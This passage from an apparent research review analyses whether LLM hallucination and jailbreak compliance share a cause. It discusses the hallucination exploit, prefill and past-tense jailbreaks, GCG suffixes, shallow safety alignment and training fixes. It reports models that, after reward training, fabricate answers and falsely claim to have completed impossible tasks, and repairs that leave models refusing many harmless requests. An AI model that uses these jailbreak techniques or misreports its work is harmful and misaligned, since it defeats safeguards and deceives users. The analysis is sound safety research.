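- gave up a correct answer when the user doubted it,
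- gave a harmful answer to one of 390 forbidden questions inside a jailbreak prompt.

All four rates generally rose with the factor, though not steadily in every model. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of the factor, going from complete suppression to triple strength raised compliance by about nine points in the smaller models and seven in the larger ones.

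The rise in harmful answers is the most direct evidence that hallucination and harmful compliance have a common cause, but it has two weaknesses. The main results do not include a control in which the team scaled random neurons, so part of the rise could come from disturbing the model. The jailbreak prompts were also templates of the kind users shared online, so the experiment does not show what the neurons do when a prompt hides a harmful request or asks for text that supposedly already exists.

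Gao and colleagues traced the H-neurons back to pre-training. They applied each classifier, without retraining it, to the corresponding base model and measured its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen correct one. The classifiers scored well above chance (0.5) for every base model on three sets of questions. Later training had also changed the H-neurons less than most other neurons. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, H-neurons changed less, on average, than about 97% of all neurons did.

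This does not fit Lemkin's February explanation, in which RLHF taught GPT-4 to obey a request it should have questioned. However, the tests on base models measured only whether the neurons predict hallucination, and all the compliance tests used models that had already learned to follow instructions. The same neurons could signal weak knowledge in the base model and affect compliance only after later training taught the model to follow instructions.

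### How well has the finding held up?

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with stricter labels on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version, MedGemma 4B. They again found that a small set of neurons could be used to detect hallucinations. Gemma's classifiers used only four to nine neurons out of 348,160 and reached an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions from web searches.

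However, the H-neurons are better understood as samples from a larger group than as a small dedicated mechanism. Across the three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 H-neurons in Gemma had a correlation above 0.7 with the activity of a neuron outside the selection. A penalty on nonzero weights tends to keep one member of a correlated group almost arbitrarily and drop the rest. When the team repeated the selection on resampled data, it got noticeably different neurons each time.

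The causal effects were small. Suppressing the neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, and MedGemma's on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both drops were statistically significant, but they fit poorly with the theory that the neurons mainly cause hallucination, since suppressing them should then not lower accuracy. Doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy, to 49.0% for Gemma and 46.7% for MedGemma.

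A comparison with random neurons from the same layers gave 48.2% for Gemma, so more than half of its drop may come from disturbing those layers, whichever neurons are chosen. The same comparison gave 50.4% for MedGemma, with no such drop. Cavus and colleagues did not check whether the interventions damaged other abilities, and they list that check as the most important next step.

The replication measured only whether answers were correct and did not repeat the tests with false premises or harmful requests. It therefore supports the use of H-neurons for detecting hallucination, but adds no evidence about the connection with harmful compliance beyond what Gao and colleagues provided.

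Other work casts doubt on a single cause even for hallucination alone. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on H-neurons in six areas, including law, finance, moral reasoning and insecure code. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 in the area they were trained on and 0.563 in a different one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that a Llama model, after being trained to decline one kind of question it hallucinated on, declined 82% of that kind but only 28% of another.

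All these experiments study facts that a model gets wrong. None tests the kind of hallucination Lemkin used, in which a model attributes text to a source that does not contain it. If the signs of a made-up legal fact differ from those of a made-up scientific one, the signs of an invented passage may differ from both.

### When a more truthful model is less safe

If over-compliance causes both hallucination and harmful compliance, a change that makes a model more truthful should also make it safer. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) found that making Llama-3-8B-Instruct more truthful made it less safe.

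In one study, researchers trained a small addition to a model on wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They used it to find a direction in the model's internal states that led towards false answers, then pushed those states the opposite way. At a medium strength, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 14.4% to 20.2%, but the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose from 0.8% to 27.9% on one public set and from 0.3% to 40.9% on another. At the greatest strength, accuracy was 26.1% and the unsafe shares were 74.8% and 66.5% respectively. Two existing methods for improving truthfulness also made the model less safe.

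Mahmoud and colleagues found that some of the attention heads that contributed to false answers also contributed to refusals, and that disabling the 20 heads with the greatest overlap made unsafe answers much more common. But if the same heads support both hallucination and refusal, weakening them reduces hallucination while making the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so the two failures may not rise and fall together even though they share components.

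The conflict with Gao and colleagues may come from what each team counted as an improvement. A model can avoid a false answer by giving the true one or by declining to answer. Mahmoud and colleagues focused on cases where the model has the correct fact but fails to state it, so their intervention may have made the model more likely to provide information in general. In all four of Gao and colleagues' tests, a model does better by resisting what the prompt asks or suggests. Training a model to resist prompts in general could reduce both false and harmful answers, while making it more likely to provide information could reduce false answers but increase harmful ones.

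### A mathematical argument for a common cause

Jin and colleagues tried to derive the connection mathematically. They describe jailbreaks and hallucinations as two optimization problems, each with a loss, a number that falls as the attacker gets closer to the goal. For a jailbreak, the loss is

L_jailbreak = −log p(y* | x)

where x is the altered input and y* is the harmful output the attacker wants. For a hallucination, it is

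L_hallucination = Σᵢ [ −log Aᵢₜ + λ × Σⱼ≠ₜ log Aᵢⱼ ]

Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that output token i gives to input token j. The loss falls as attention concentrates on one chosen token t, and λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes attention to other tokens. The formula treats a hallucination as misplaced attention and doesn't depend on whether the output is false.

The paper has two main propositions. The first is that the two losses approach the same value as the model concentrates on its targets, provided that λ shrinks to zero. The second is that the gradients of the two losses, which show how each loss responds to small changes in the input, align when λ is large. No value of λ meets both conditions, so the propositions describe different versions of the hallucination loss and cannot be combined into one account of it.

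The proof about the losses has a more basic problem. It sets the difference between the two losses to zero and solves for the attention shares that would make this true, which assumes the equality it is supposed to establish. The equality can also fail under the paper's own conditions. These send the raw scores of all the other output tokens to zero, but a raw score of zero does not mean a probability of zero. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the target's raw score is 10. The jailbreak loss then approaches

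log(1 + 31,999 × exp(−10)) ≈ 0.9

for each token, while the hallucination loss goes to zero if λ shrinks fast enough. Even a valid proof would establish little about causes, because any two losses fall when an optimizer succeeds in minimizing them.

The argument about gradients depends on a term that appears in the gradients for both hallucination and harmful compliance. That term comes from the attention layer the model uses to compute its output, so it would appear in the gradient of almost any loss that passes through that layer, including the loss for a correct and harmless answer.

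Jin and colleagues tested the propositions on their two vision-language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, using 50 commonsense prompts and no images. Both losses fell over 80 steps, and the similarity of the gradients stayed above 0.93 for values of λ from 0.1 to 100. The similarity was nearly as high for small values of λ as for large ones, although the proposition implies high similarity only for large values. The paper does not report results for a harmless target output, which would have been a useful control.

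### Do defences against one failure help with the other?

In the same paper, Jin and colleagues also tested four methods on both hallucination and jailbreaks. Two reduce hallucination by changing how a model uses attention or the image, and two defend against jailbreaks by adding safety instructions to the prompt.

The jailbreak defences raised the share of correct answers on two hallucination benchmarks by 10.6 to 15.2 percentage points, from baselines between 12.8% and 19.6%. The hallucination methods lowered the success rates of two image-based jailbreaks by 40.4 to 51.6 points. On MiniGPT-4, one hallucination method reduced a jailbreak's success rate from 74.8% to 25.2%, almost as low as the 23.6% reached with the better jailbreak defence.

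These effects are large, but a shared cause is only one possible explanation. One of the jailbreak defences tells the model to examine the image carefully, and the other tells it to write down its thoughts before answering. Either instruction could help with a question about an optical illusion, even if hallucination and jailbreaks have different causes. A method that changes how the model reads an image could also disrupt an attack that depends on the image. Lemkin's exploit uses only text, and Mahmoud and colleagues got their opposite result with a text model.

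### Models trained to comply with harm

Changing one behaviour and measuring the other is a cleaner way to look for a common cause. Kabir and Tiganj (2026) did this in *Behind Harmful Compliance* with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They made versions of each model that comply with harmful requests, using supervised training on harmful responses, reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful compliance, or removal of the refusal direction. They then asked each version about things that do not exist and counted how often it answered as if they did.

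After reinforcement learning, the models made up answers almost every time. They also claimed to have completed impossible tasks, such as actions that needed tools they did not have. Nobody had trained them to do either. The reward favoured compliance with harmful requests, and the models apparently learned to comply with everything.

Kabir and Tiganj then continued the reinforcement learning for 50 steps, now rewarding the models for acknowledging what they could not do or did not know. They used only 16 training prompts, and the topics they list for these prompts do not include harmful requests.

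| Version | Llama: made-up answers | Llama: harmful compliance | Qwen: made-up answers | Qwen: harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0% | 23.3% | 60.8% | 23.6% |
| Supervised training on harmful responses | 98.3% | 46.0% | 96.8% | 67.3% |
| Reinforcement learning for harmful compliance | 97.0% | 80.7% | 98.8% | 74.4% |
| The same, plus 50 steps on admitting limits | 2.0% | 75.6% | 78.8% | 73.6% |
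| Refusal direction removed | 12.5% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 68.7% |

In the third row, training for one failure produced the other, which looks like strong support for a common cause. But the fourth row shows that hallucination can be reversed while harmful compliance remains high. After the extra steps, Llama made up answers less often than the original model did, yet it complied with harmful requests more than three times as often. Qwen recovered only partly, and it had been much more likely to make things up from the start.

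Removing the refusal direction also separates hallucination from harmful compliance in Llama. Harmful compliance more than tripled, while made-up answers became slightly less common. If Llama needed that direction to admit ignorance, made-up answers should have become more common. In Qwen, they rose by about 15 points, so the direction may matter for both behaviours there. The high figures for supervised training are harder to interpret, because that training also damaged the models' general abilities and often left their answers confused.

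Together with the work of Son and colleagues, these results suggest that refusals due to ignorance and refusals due to harm share a general step of declining, triggered by separate signals. Training that rewards constant compliance can suppress this step, and further training can then restore it for ignorance but not for harm. The shared step is not simply the refusal direction, as Llama's behaviour without that direction shows. The evidence comes from two fairly small models, with one training run for each version, so the exact percentages could change if the experiments were repeated.

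The separation means that a repair for Lemkin's exploit could be effective but narrow. Training a model to detect that the requested part is missing might stop the exploit at its first step, even if the model became no better at recognizing harm. But the model could still be just as likely to continue a disguised harmful passage when the user openly asked it to write more.

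## Why might changing RLHF fail to close the gap?

Training a model to report that a passage is missing would be a change to its training, and Lemkin doubted that such changes would help. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers can mostly stop DAN and similar prompts by fine-tuning a model to resist instructions to ignore its rules.
2. These jailbreaks must also include the harmful request itself, which current models can recognize. Lemkin takes this point from Wu and colleagues and concludes that such jailbreaks "appear to have an upper limit".
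3. The hallucination exploit hides the harmful text and never tells the model to ignore anything, so it does not compete with the fine-tuning.
4. Simply modifying RLHF is therefore unlikely to stop it.

The first three steps show only that training a model to resist instructions to drop the rules would miss the exploit. The fourth step follows only if RLHF cannot teach a model to resist anything except instructions, a premise Lemkin never states in the paper.

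That premise is false, because nothing in the RLHF objective limits the reward to prompts that contain a particular kind of instruction. A reward model can give election disinformation a low score whatever prompt led to it, and a high score to a reply saying that a passage does not exist. OpenAI's training had already reduced a similar behaviour. InstructGPT added unsupported information about half as often as GPT-3, although no prompt had told GPT-3 to invent anything.

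Lemkin's conclusion could still be right for other reasons. The remark that RLHF covers only one "setting" is closer to what later research found. That research did not test the hallucination exploit, so its relevance here is an inference.

### Training covers few of the possible inputs

Developers can collect human judgments on only a tiny part of what users might type. Chaudhari and colleagues define context coverage as the share of possible prompts that have feedback, and output coverage as the share of possible responses to those prompts that have feedback. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, though most of them are meaningless. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts.

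Even a reward model that fits its training data perfectly can be wrong about other inputs. Many functions fit the same data, and Chaudhari and colleagues point out that almost all of them misrepresent what people would prefer on inputs outside that data.

Low coverage cannot be the whole explanation. Coverage is just as low for plain harmful requests, yet models often refuse these in wordings that never appeared in training. The trained behaviour carries over to a new input only if that input is similar enough to the training examples. If it isn't, the result is mismatched generalization.

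In the formula for the RLHF optimum, the probability of a safe continuation depends heavily on the reward. In the earlier example, the reference model produces a harmful continuation with probability 0.9 and a safe one with probability 0.1, and β = 1. If the reward model scores the safe continuation 10 points higher, its probability rises to 99.96%. If both continuations get the same score, the odds are multiplied by exp(0) = 1 and the probability of the safe one stays at 10%.

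Training harder does not help in the second case. Reducing β from 1 to 0.1 raises the factor for a reward gap of 10 from exp(10) to exp(100), but the factor for a gap of zero stays at 1. Training makes the result worse if the reward model scores the harmful continuation slightly higher, perhaps because it completes the user's task. If the difference is 2 points and β = 1, the probability of the safe continuation falls from 10% to about 1.5%, and a smaller β would reduce it further.

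For the hallucination exploit, the more likely problem is that the training set contained no prompts of this kind, so the reward model never scored a response to one. A reward gap of zero is less likely because the disguise hides harmful text only in the prompt. The reward model scores the finished response, which is in plain language, so it could probably recognize election disinformation.

In that case the formula makes no prediction, because the RLHF objective averages only over training prompts. The model's behavior on other prompts depends on how the changes to its parameters generalize. If the changes did not generalize at all, the safe continuation would keep its original probability of 10%. The training prompts for GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can check whether they included anything similar.

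A developer who knows about the exploit can add examples of it to the training set, but attackers can change the disguise or combine it with another technique. In a small test on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, Shida and colleagues found that combining attack techniques raised the success rate from 14.3% to 71.4%. They interpret this as evidence that safety training generalizes less widely than a model's abilities do.

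### Training rarely reaches the states that need correcting

Even when the training set includes the right prompts, RLHF can correct only what the model does during training, because the reward model scores responses that the model itself generates.

As a model gets better at refusing harmful requests immediately, it gets fewer chances during training to learn to stop after it has begun a harmful answer. Suppose it refuses at the first token 99.9% of the time. Of 10,000 responses it generates to harmful requests during training, about 10 won't start with a refusal, and only those 10 can provide practice in stopping partway through. If training raises the refusal rate to 99.99%, the expected number falls to one.

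The average reward hardly reflects the problem. If 10 out of 10,000 responses each score 10 points less than a refusal, replacing them with refusals would raise the average by only 0.01.

The few harmful responses also provide little information about where the model should have stopped. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that reward models usually return one number for a complete response, because people are unlikely to give feedback on unfinished sentences. A low score therefore does not identify the token where the response went wrong. Training can then improve the score by making the first token of a refusal even more likely, without changing how the model behaves later in a response.

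This is a weakness of the training procedure and not of the RLHF objective. The exact solution for whole responses also determines what should follow any response prefix:

p(continuation | x, prefix) ∝ p₀(continuation | x, prefix) × exp(r(x, prefix + continuation) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the harmful and safe continuations in the earlier example both follow a harmful opening. With a reward gap of 10, an ideally trained model would abandon the harmful answer 99.96% of the time. A real model can do so far less often because its training rarely includes such openings.

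The ideal result also requires the reward model to score an abandoned harmful answer higher than a completed one. It might not do so if the opening alone is enough for a low score. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) analyses this case mathematically. At each position, the training gradient, which determines how the parameters change, depends on how strongly the choice of token is related to the expected harm of the whole response. Once the harmfulness of the response is settled, every remaining choice has the same expected harm, so the gradient is zero. Training then does not favour a late refusal, however often the model reaches that point.

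### Shallow alignment

If training seldom corrects the later part of a response, its effects should be concentrated at the beginning. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They obtained harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. At each token of these answers, they measured the KL divergence between the chat model's next-token distribution and its base model's. This is the distance D needed to test whether a hallucinating model returns to its state before RLHF. The divergence was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

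Those first tokens are very predictable. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful instructions with one of two standard refusal phrases, and Gemma began 96.7% with a single phrase.

Starting a response with a refusal phrase can make even a base model look safe. The Llama base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues started its responses with one of five refusal phrases, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Pre-training had evidently taught both models that text which begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its visible effect by teaching the model to begin with a refusal.

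The team illustrates the danger with an extreme case. If h₁ is the first token of a harmful answer, then

P(harmful answer | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of the answer | x, h₁)

Training could reduce the first factor to 0 and leave the second at 1. The model would then never give the harmful answer by itself, but would always complete it if something else supplied h₁.

Llama-2-7B-Chat was less extreme, but it became much less safe when the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer. With 5 tokens supplied, 42.1% of its responses were harmful. The rate rose to 51.5% with 10 tokens and 57.0% with 40, so most of the increase came from the first few tokens. Even with 40 tokens, 43% of the responses were not harmful, so the model did not simply continue every harmful text.

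Qi and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to the sampling problem in RLHF. Supervised training has a similar gap because people who write model answers would hardly ever start with harmful instructions and then refuse. The preference data may add to the problem. *Shallow Preference Signals* found that the differences between preferred and rejected responses are often concentrated in the early tokens. A reward model trained on such data could learn to judge a response mainly by its opening.

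Lemkin calls RLHF shallow because it covers too few kinds of text, while Qi and colleagues mean that its effects do not extend far into a response. The hallucination exploit may depend on both weaknesses. Low coverage could explain why GPT-4 wrote the harmful opening, and shallow alignment in Qi and colleagues' sense could explain why it then continued.

The models in this experiment date from 2023 and early 2024, and the effect of safety training is not always limited to the first few tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, began to answer Anthropic's disguised request and then refused. Shallow alignment is therefore common but not universal, and its strength in GPT-4 is unknown.

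### Why would the effect fade along a response?

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. On harmful instructions, the KL divergence between the chat model and its base model fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. A divergence of 1.8 means that tokens drawn from the chat model are typically about six times as likely under the chat model as under the base model. At 0.5, they are typically about 1.65 times as likely, so the two models still differ, but much less.

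Bach and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. Later tokens depend on longer chains of computation, which the team expects to weaken the training signal. Early tokens also influence every later token, so the parameters that determine a response's opening should receive signals from many later positions. The team argues that the decline affects supervised training, RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO), because all three calculate the probability of a response token by token. DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

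This argument is plausible but falls short of a proof. The three methods share the token-by-token calculation, but they weight the tokens differently. In RLHF, for example, a response's influence on training depends on its reward, and the team's general formula leaves out this weight.

The KL divergence also reflects changes unrelated to safety. Bach and colleagues counted the tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did. The count fell from 45 at early positions to 35 at later ones for harmful requests, and from 30 to 25 for ordinary instructions. Most of the frequent tokens were punctuation, formatting or common words, so some of the decline must come from learning the general style of a chat response. The comparison was also imperfect because the base model came from Llama 3.1 and the chat model from Llama 3.

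Still, the difference between the two models affects safety. When the team reduced the probability of base-favoured tokens during generation, the success rate of a short prefill attack fell from 47.5% to 0.2%.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a more precise explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a response has begun, a base model can often predict how it will continue, a tendency they call autoregressive consistency. For example, after a few words of apology, the rest of a refusal is fairly predictable. In the ideal form of this tendency, for any small number ε, there is a position after which the base model gives each next token in the response a probability above 1 − ε.

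A model computes a raw score for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. If one token already has almost all the probability, small changes to the scores make little difference. From this, Lyu and colleagues derive a limit for the later positions:

size of the gradient of the next-token probabilities < C × √(2ε)

C is an upper limit on how strongly the parameters affect the raw scores. If ε is 0.0001, the gradient is less than 1.4% of C. Training on a complete refusal would then mainly change the probability of its opening words, because the base model already assigns high probability to the rest.

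The same limit applies to training meant to make a harmful response less likely. DPO can use complete harmful responses as rejected examples, so it does not depend on the model generating them during training. But if the base model gives each later token a probability close to 1, the gradients at those tokens are small. DPO can also make a whole harmful response unlikely by reducing the probability of its first token alone.

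The team proves the limit for supervised training and DPO at initialization, before training has changed the base model. Another theorem extends the limit to a fixed number of training steps, assuming the model's outputs change smoothly with its parameters. The more steps there are, the smaller each one must be, so the theorem covers only training that moves the parameters a limited distance. Neither result covers RLHF with a reward model. However, the limit on the gradient of the probabilities does not depend on the training method, so RLHF might face a similar obstacle.

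The larger problem is that real base models are much less certain than the ideal case requires. Lyu and colleagues measured the next-token probabilities of two Llama base models on refusals and harmful answers to 256 instructions. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off near 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the limit is C, which would hold for any distribution, so the limit is uninformative at the measured values.

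The team describes these measurements as a "soft" version of the ideal case and argues that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings would be equally good. Supervised training raises a correct token's own score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.99 for a very unlikely token with p = 0.01 and 0.5 for a token with p = 0.5, so later tokens would receive about half as much correction as a very unexpected first token. That could contribute to shallow alignment, but it probably does not explain the whole decline.

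What the model is currently writing may also matter more than where it is in the response. In another experiment, Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and let the model continue from there. Despite the safe opening, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it produced harmful responses more than 75% of the time.

None of these explanations makes shallow alignment inevitable. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of DPO suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO.

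### Is some failure unavoidable?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, make a stronger claim. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it completely will always leave some prompt that brings it back. They treat the model as a mixture of two text sources:

P = w × P_bad + (1 − w) × P_good

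P_bad tends to produce some unwanted behaviour, P_good does not, and w is the weight of P_bad before the user has entered a prompt. The main theorem depends on three conditions:

- The weight w is greater than zero.
- P_bad continues to behave badly on average after every possible prompt.
- P_bad and P_good remain distinguishable. However many sentences P_bad has produced, the average KL divergence between the two sources' predictions for the next sentence is greater than some positive number d.

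If these conditions hold, a prompt exists that makes the model behave almost as badly as P_bad. Its length in sentences is

[log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4] / d

where ε now stands for how close the model's behaviour must come to that of P_bad.

The proof builds the prompt from sentences that P_bad would be likely to produce. On average, each sentence raises the log-odds that the text comes from P_bad by at least about d. Suppose the log-odds start at −18, which gives P_bad a weight of about 1.5 in 100 million, and d is 5. After four sentences, the log-odds are −18 + 4 × 5 = 2, and P_bad has a weight of 88%. The values −18 and 5 are both within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models.

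By the same calculation, making bad behaviour rarer provides limited protection. Halving w adds only log(2) / 5, or about 0.14 of a sentence, to the required length. Generating several responses and choosing the best-behaved one helps similarly little, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the number of responses.

RLHF might even make the unwanted behaviour easier to bring back. The estimate of d was about five times as high for Llama 2 13B Chat as for its base model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF reduces the weight of the bad behaviour but separates it more clearly from good behaviour, so each sentence of the prompt has a greater effect.

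The experiments provide only indirect support for the theorem. Researchers cannot extract P_bad from a real model, so the team instead used a version of Llama 2 they had fine-tuned to show the unwanted behaviour. They also tested agreeableness and anti-immigration statements, not instructions for causing harm. As the prompts became longer, the chat model's behaviour did move towards that of the fine-tuned version, roughly as the theory predicts.

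The condition that w is fixed and positive excludes more models than it appears to. Suppose a model has at most a 1% chance of making its next sentence harmful, whatever text comes before it. The chance of ten harmful sentences in a row is at most 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, and it keeps falling as the text gets longer. Such a model cannot contain a source with a fixed positive weight that keeps producing mostly harmful text, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem does not address whether training can produce such a model, and the question remains open.

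The prompts in the proof are also quite different from the hallucination exploit. They add more and more text typical of the bad behaviour, with no disguise and no missing passage. The two are most similar after GPT-4 has written the harmful opening, which might make further harmful text more likely in the same way.

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous device, and a query, which is the wording used to ask about it. The attacker can change only the query. They prove that if alignment leaves harmful answers about the concept among the model's possible outputs, some queries will still jailbreak the model.

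This assumption fits the RLHF formula, in which a finite reward never reduces a positive probability to zero. However, a response that the model would produce once in 10²⁰ attempts doesn't matter in practice. Su and colleagues also attribute part of the problem to the standard RLHF objective, which combines helpfulness and harmlessness even though they require different things, and they propose a modified objective. Their results therefore give no reason to think every change to RLHF would be useless.

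*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) studies limits that hold for any training algorithm, but only for a fixed reward and a fixed base model. A developer who changes the reward is no longer subject to the same limit.

### RLHF or any fine-tuning?

Some of these problems come from RLHF itself, while others affect any method that fine-tunes a model on examples:

| Possible cause of the gap | Supervised training | DPO | RLHF |
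|---|---|---|---|
| No similar prompts in the training data | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| The reward does not distinguish safe from harmful continuations | No reward used | No separate reward model, but the preference pairs can have the same flaw | Applies |
| The model rarely generates the states that need correction | Does not apply directly, but people rarely write such examples | Avoidable, since the pairs can include harmful responses | Applies |
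| The base model is already confident about later tokens | Proved for an ideal case | Proved for an ideal case | Plausible but not proved |
| Harmful behaviour remains possible | Applies | Applies | Applies |

The sampling problem is the most specific to RLHF, because RLHF learns from responses that the model generates. Developers could address it within RLHF by starting some training responses partway through a harmful answer and rewarding the model for stopping. They could also include requests for passages that do not exist and reward the model for saying so.

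Lemkin's conclusion is most convincing for changes that only train the model harder on familiar examples, such as larger penalties for obeying DAN or a smaller β. Those changes would do little for prompts and half-finished answers that never appear in training. The argument gives much less reason to expect that adding these cases to training would fail.

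## Which changes to training have closed gaps of this kind?

Researchers have narrowed several gaps in safety training that resemble the one Lemkin found, and closed some almost completely. Some fixes add training examples, and others change the reward or the training method. Nobody tested these fixes on Lemkin's exploit, so they are evidence about it only to the extent that the gaps are similar.

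### Adding examples of one attack

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, reworded harmful requests as questions about the past. They tried 20 rewordings of each of 100 requests and counted a success if any of the 20 worked. The success rate rose from 0% for plain requests to 74% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o. Like the hallucination exploit, these questions contain no instruction to drop the rules, but they state the harmful subject openly.

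The fix changed only the training examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion wrote 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, paired each with a short refusal, and used them to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. They kept the other 50 requests for testing. To stop the model from refusing everything, they mixed in varying numbers of ordinary conversations.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Attack success rate | Refusals of harmless requests |
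|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples closed the gap for requests the model had not seen in training. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning can only teach a model to resist instructions. However, the test questions used the same kind of rewording as the training examples, so the experiment shows that the repair extends to new subjects but not whether it extends to new attacks. The training also made the model refuse many more harmless requests, which in this test covered the same topics as the harmful ones.

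Other results in the paper suggest that such repairs can be narrow. GCG suffixes, which are strings of characters that an automated search finds, succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense questions still succeeded on 65% of requests to GPT-4o, by the same judge. R2D2, an open model that its developers had trained specifically against GCG, answered 98% of the requests when they were put in the past tense, though it also answered 23% of them without any rewording.

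Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGuard*, repeated the repair on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When refusals made up 30% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from between 28% and 51% to between 0% and 8%, but the models then refused 80% to 98.5% of a set of harmless requests that look harmful. With 5% refusals, the success rate fell from 38% to 0% on Gemma-2-9B but only from 51% to 47% on Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma's score on a test of general knowledge also dropped, from 72.2% to 43.1%. DPO lowered the attack's success rate by only one to four percentage points.

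Park and colleagues then changed the method to try to limit the damage. They identified attention heads that mattered only when the attack succeeded, and learned multipliers that made the model refuse when applied to those heads' output. They fine-tuned the model on refusals with the multipliers in place, so that it had to learn to refuse without relying on the vulnerable heads, and then removed the multipliers. The attack's success rate fell to between 8% and 19%, and general knowledge hardly changed, but the models still refused 67% to 88% of the harmless requests that look harmful. Llama-3.1-8B refused 66.8% of them, compared with 28.9% before any repair and 80.3% after ordinary fine-tuning with 30% refusals.

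A similar repair for Lemkin's exploit might have fewer side effects, because a model asked for a missing passage should say that the passage is missing, not refuse. If the developer added nearly identical prompts in which the passage exists, training would also encourage the model to check the text instead of refusing anything that resembles the exploit.

### Training a model to stop partway through

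An attacker can easily reword a prompt, but a successful jailbreak still has to produce harmful text in the response. Training a model to abandon a harmful response it has started could therefore stop many attacks, including some that nobody has seen.

Qi and colleagues did this by adding examples that each contain a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. In half of the cases k is zero, and in the rest it is a random number from 1 to 100. The model learns by minimising

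0.2 × average of −log p(refusal | harmful request, first k tokens of a harmful answer)
+ 0.8 × average of −log p(original answer | harmless request)

The second term keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to what they were. Qi and colleagues left the form of supervised training unchanged and needed only 256 harmful examples.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the training reduced the rate of harmful responses from 42.1% to 2.8% when 5 tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when 40 were supplied. The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens, so the training affected more of the response. The model lost little of its usefulness. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before. The training protected less completely against GCG, whose success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of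 requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another.

Bach and colleagues compared training on Qi and colleagues' examples with a method of their own on the same model. A prefill attack succeeded 23.0% of the time on the original model, 0.8% after training on the examples, and 0.5% after the new method. For GCG, the rates were 51.0%, 1.6% and 0.4%, with standard deviations of 42.9, 3.6 and 0.9 percentage points, so the small difference between the two methods means little. GCG's success rate after training on the same examples was 19.0% in one paper and 1.6% in the other, which shows how much these figures depend on the details of the test.

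The new method changes what the model learns to imitate. Its teacher is an exaggerated version of the chat model, which gives each possible next token the score

teacher's score = 1.2 × chat model's score − 0.2 × base model's score

If p is the chat model's probability for a token and p₀ is the base model's, the teacher's probability is proportional to p × (p / p₀)^0.2. This amplifies the changes that earlier training made to token probabilities, whether up or down. The training also penalises high scores for the 100 tokens that the base model favours most strongly over the chat model in harmful contexts.

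The method worked less well on newer models. The success rate of prefill attacks fell from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen3-8B, and from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted these attacks unusually well even before the method was applied, so its near-zero figures are a poor guide to other models.

Preference training can help too. The staged DPO in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* also made models more resistant to prefill attacks.

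### Harmful text in the middle of a response

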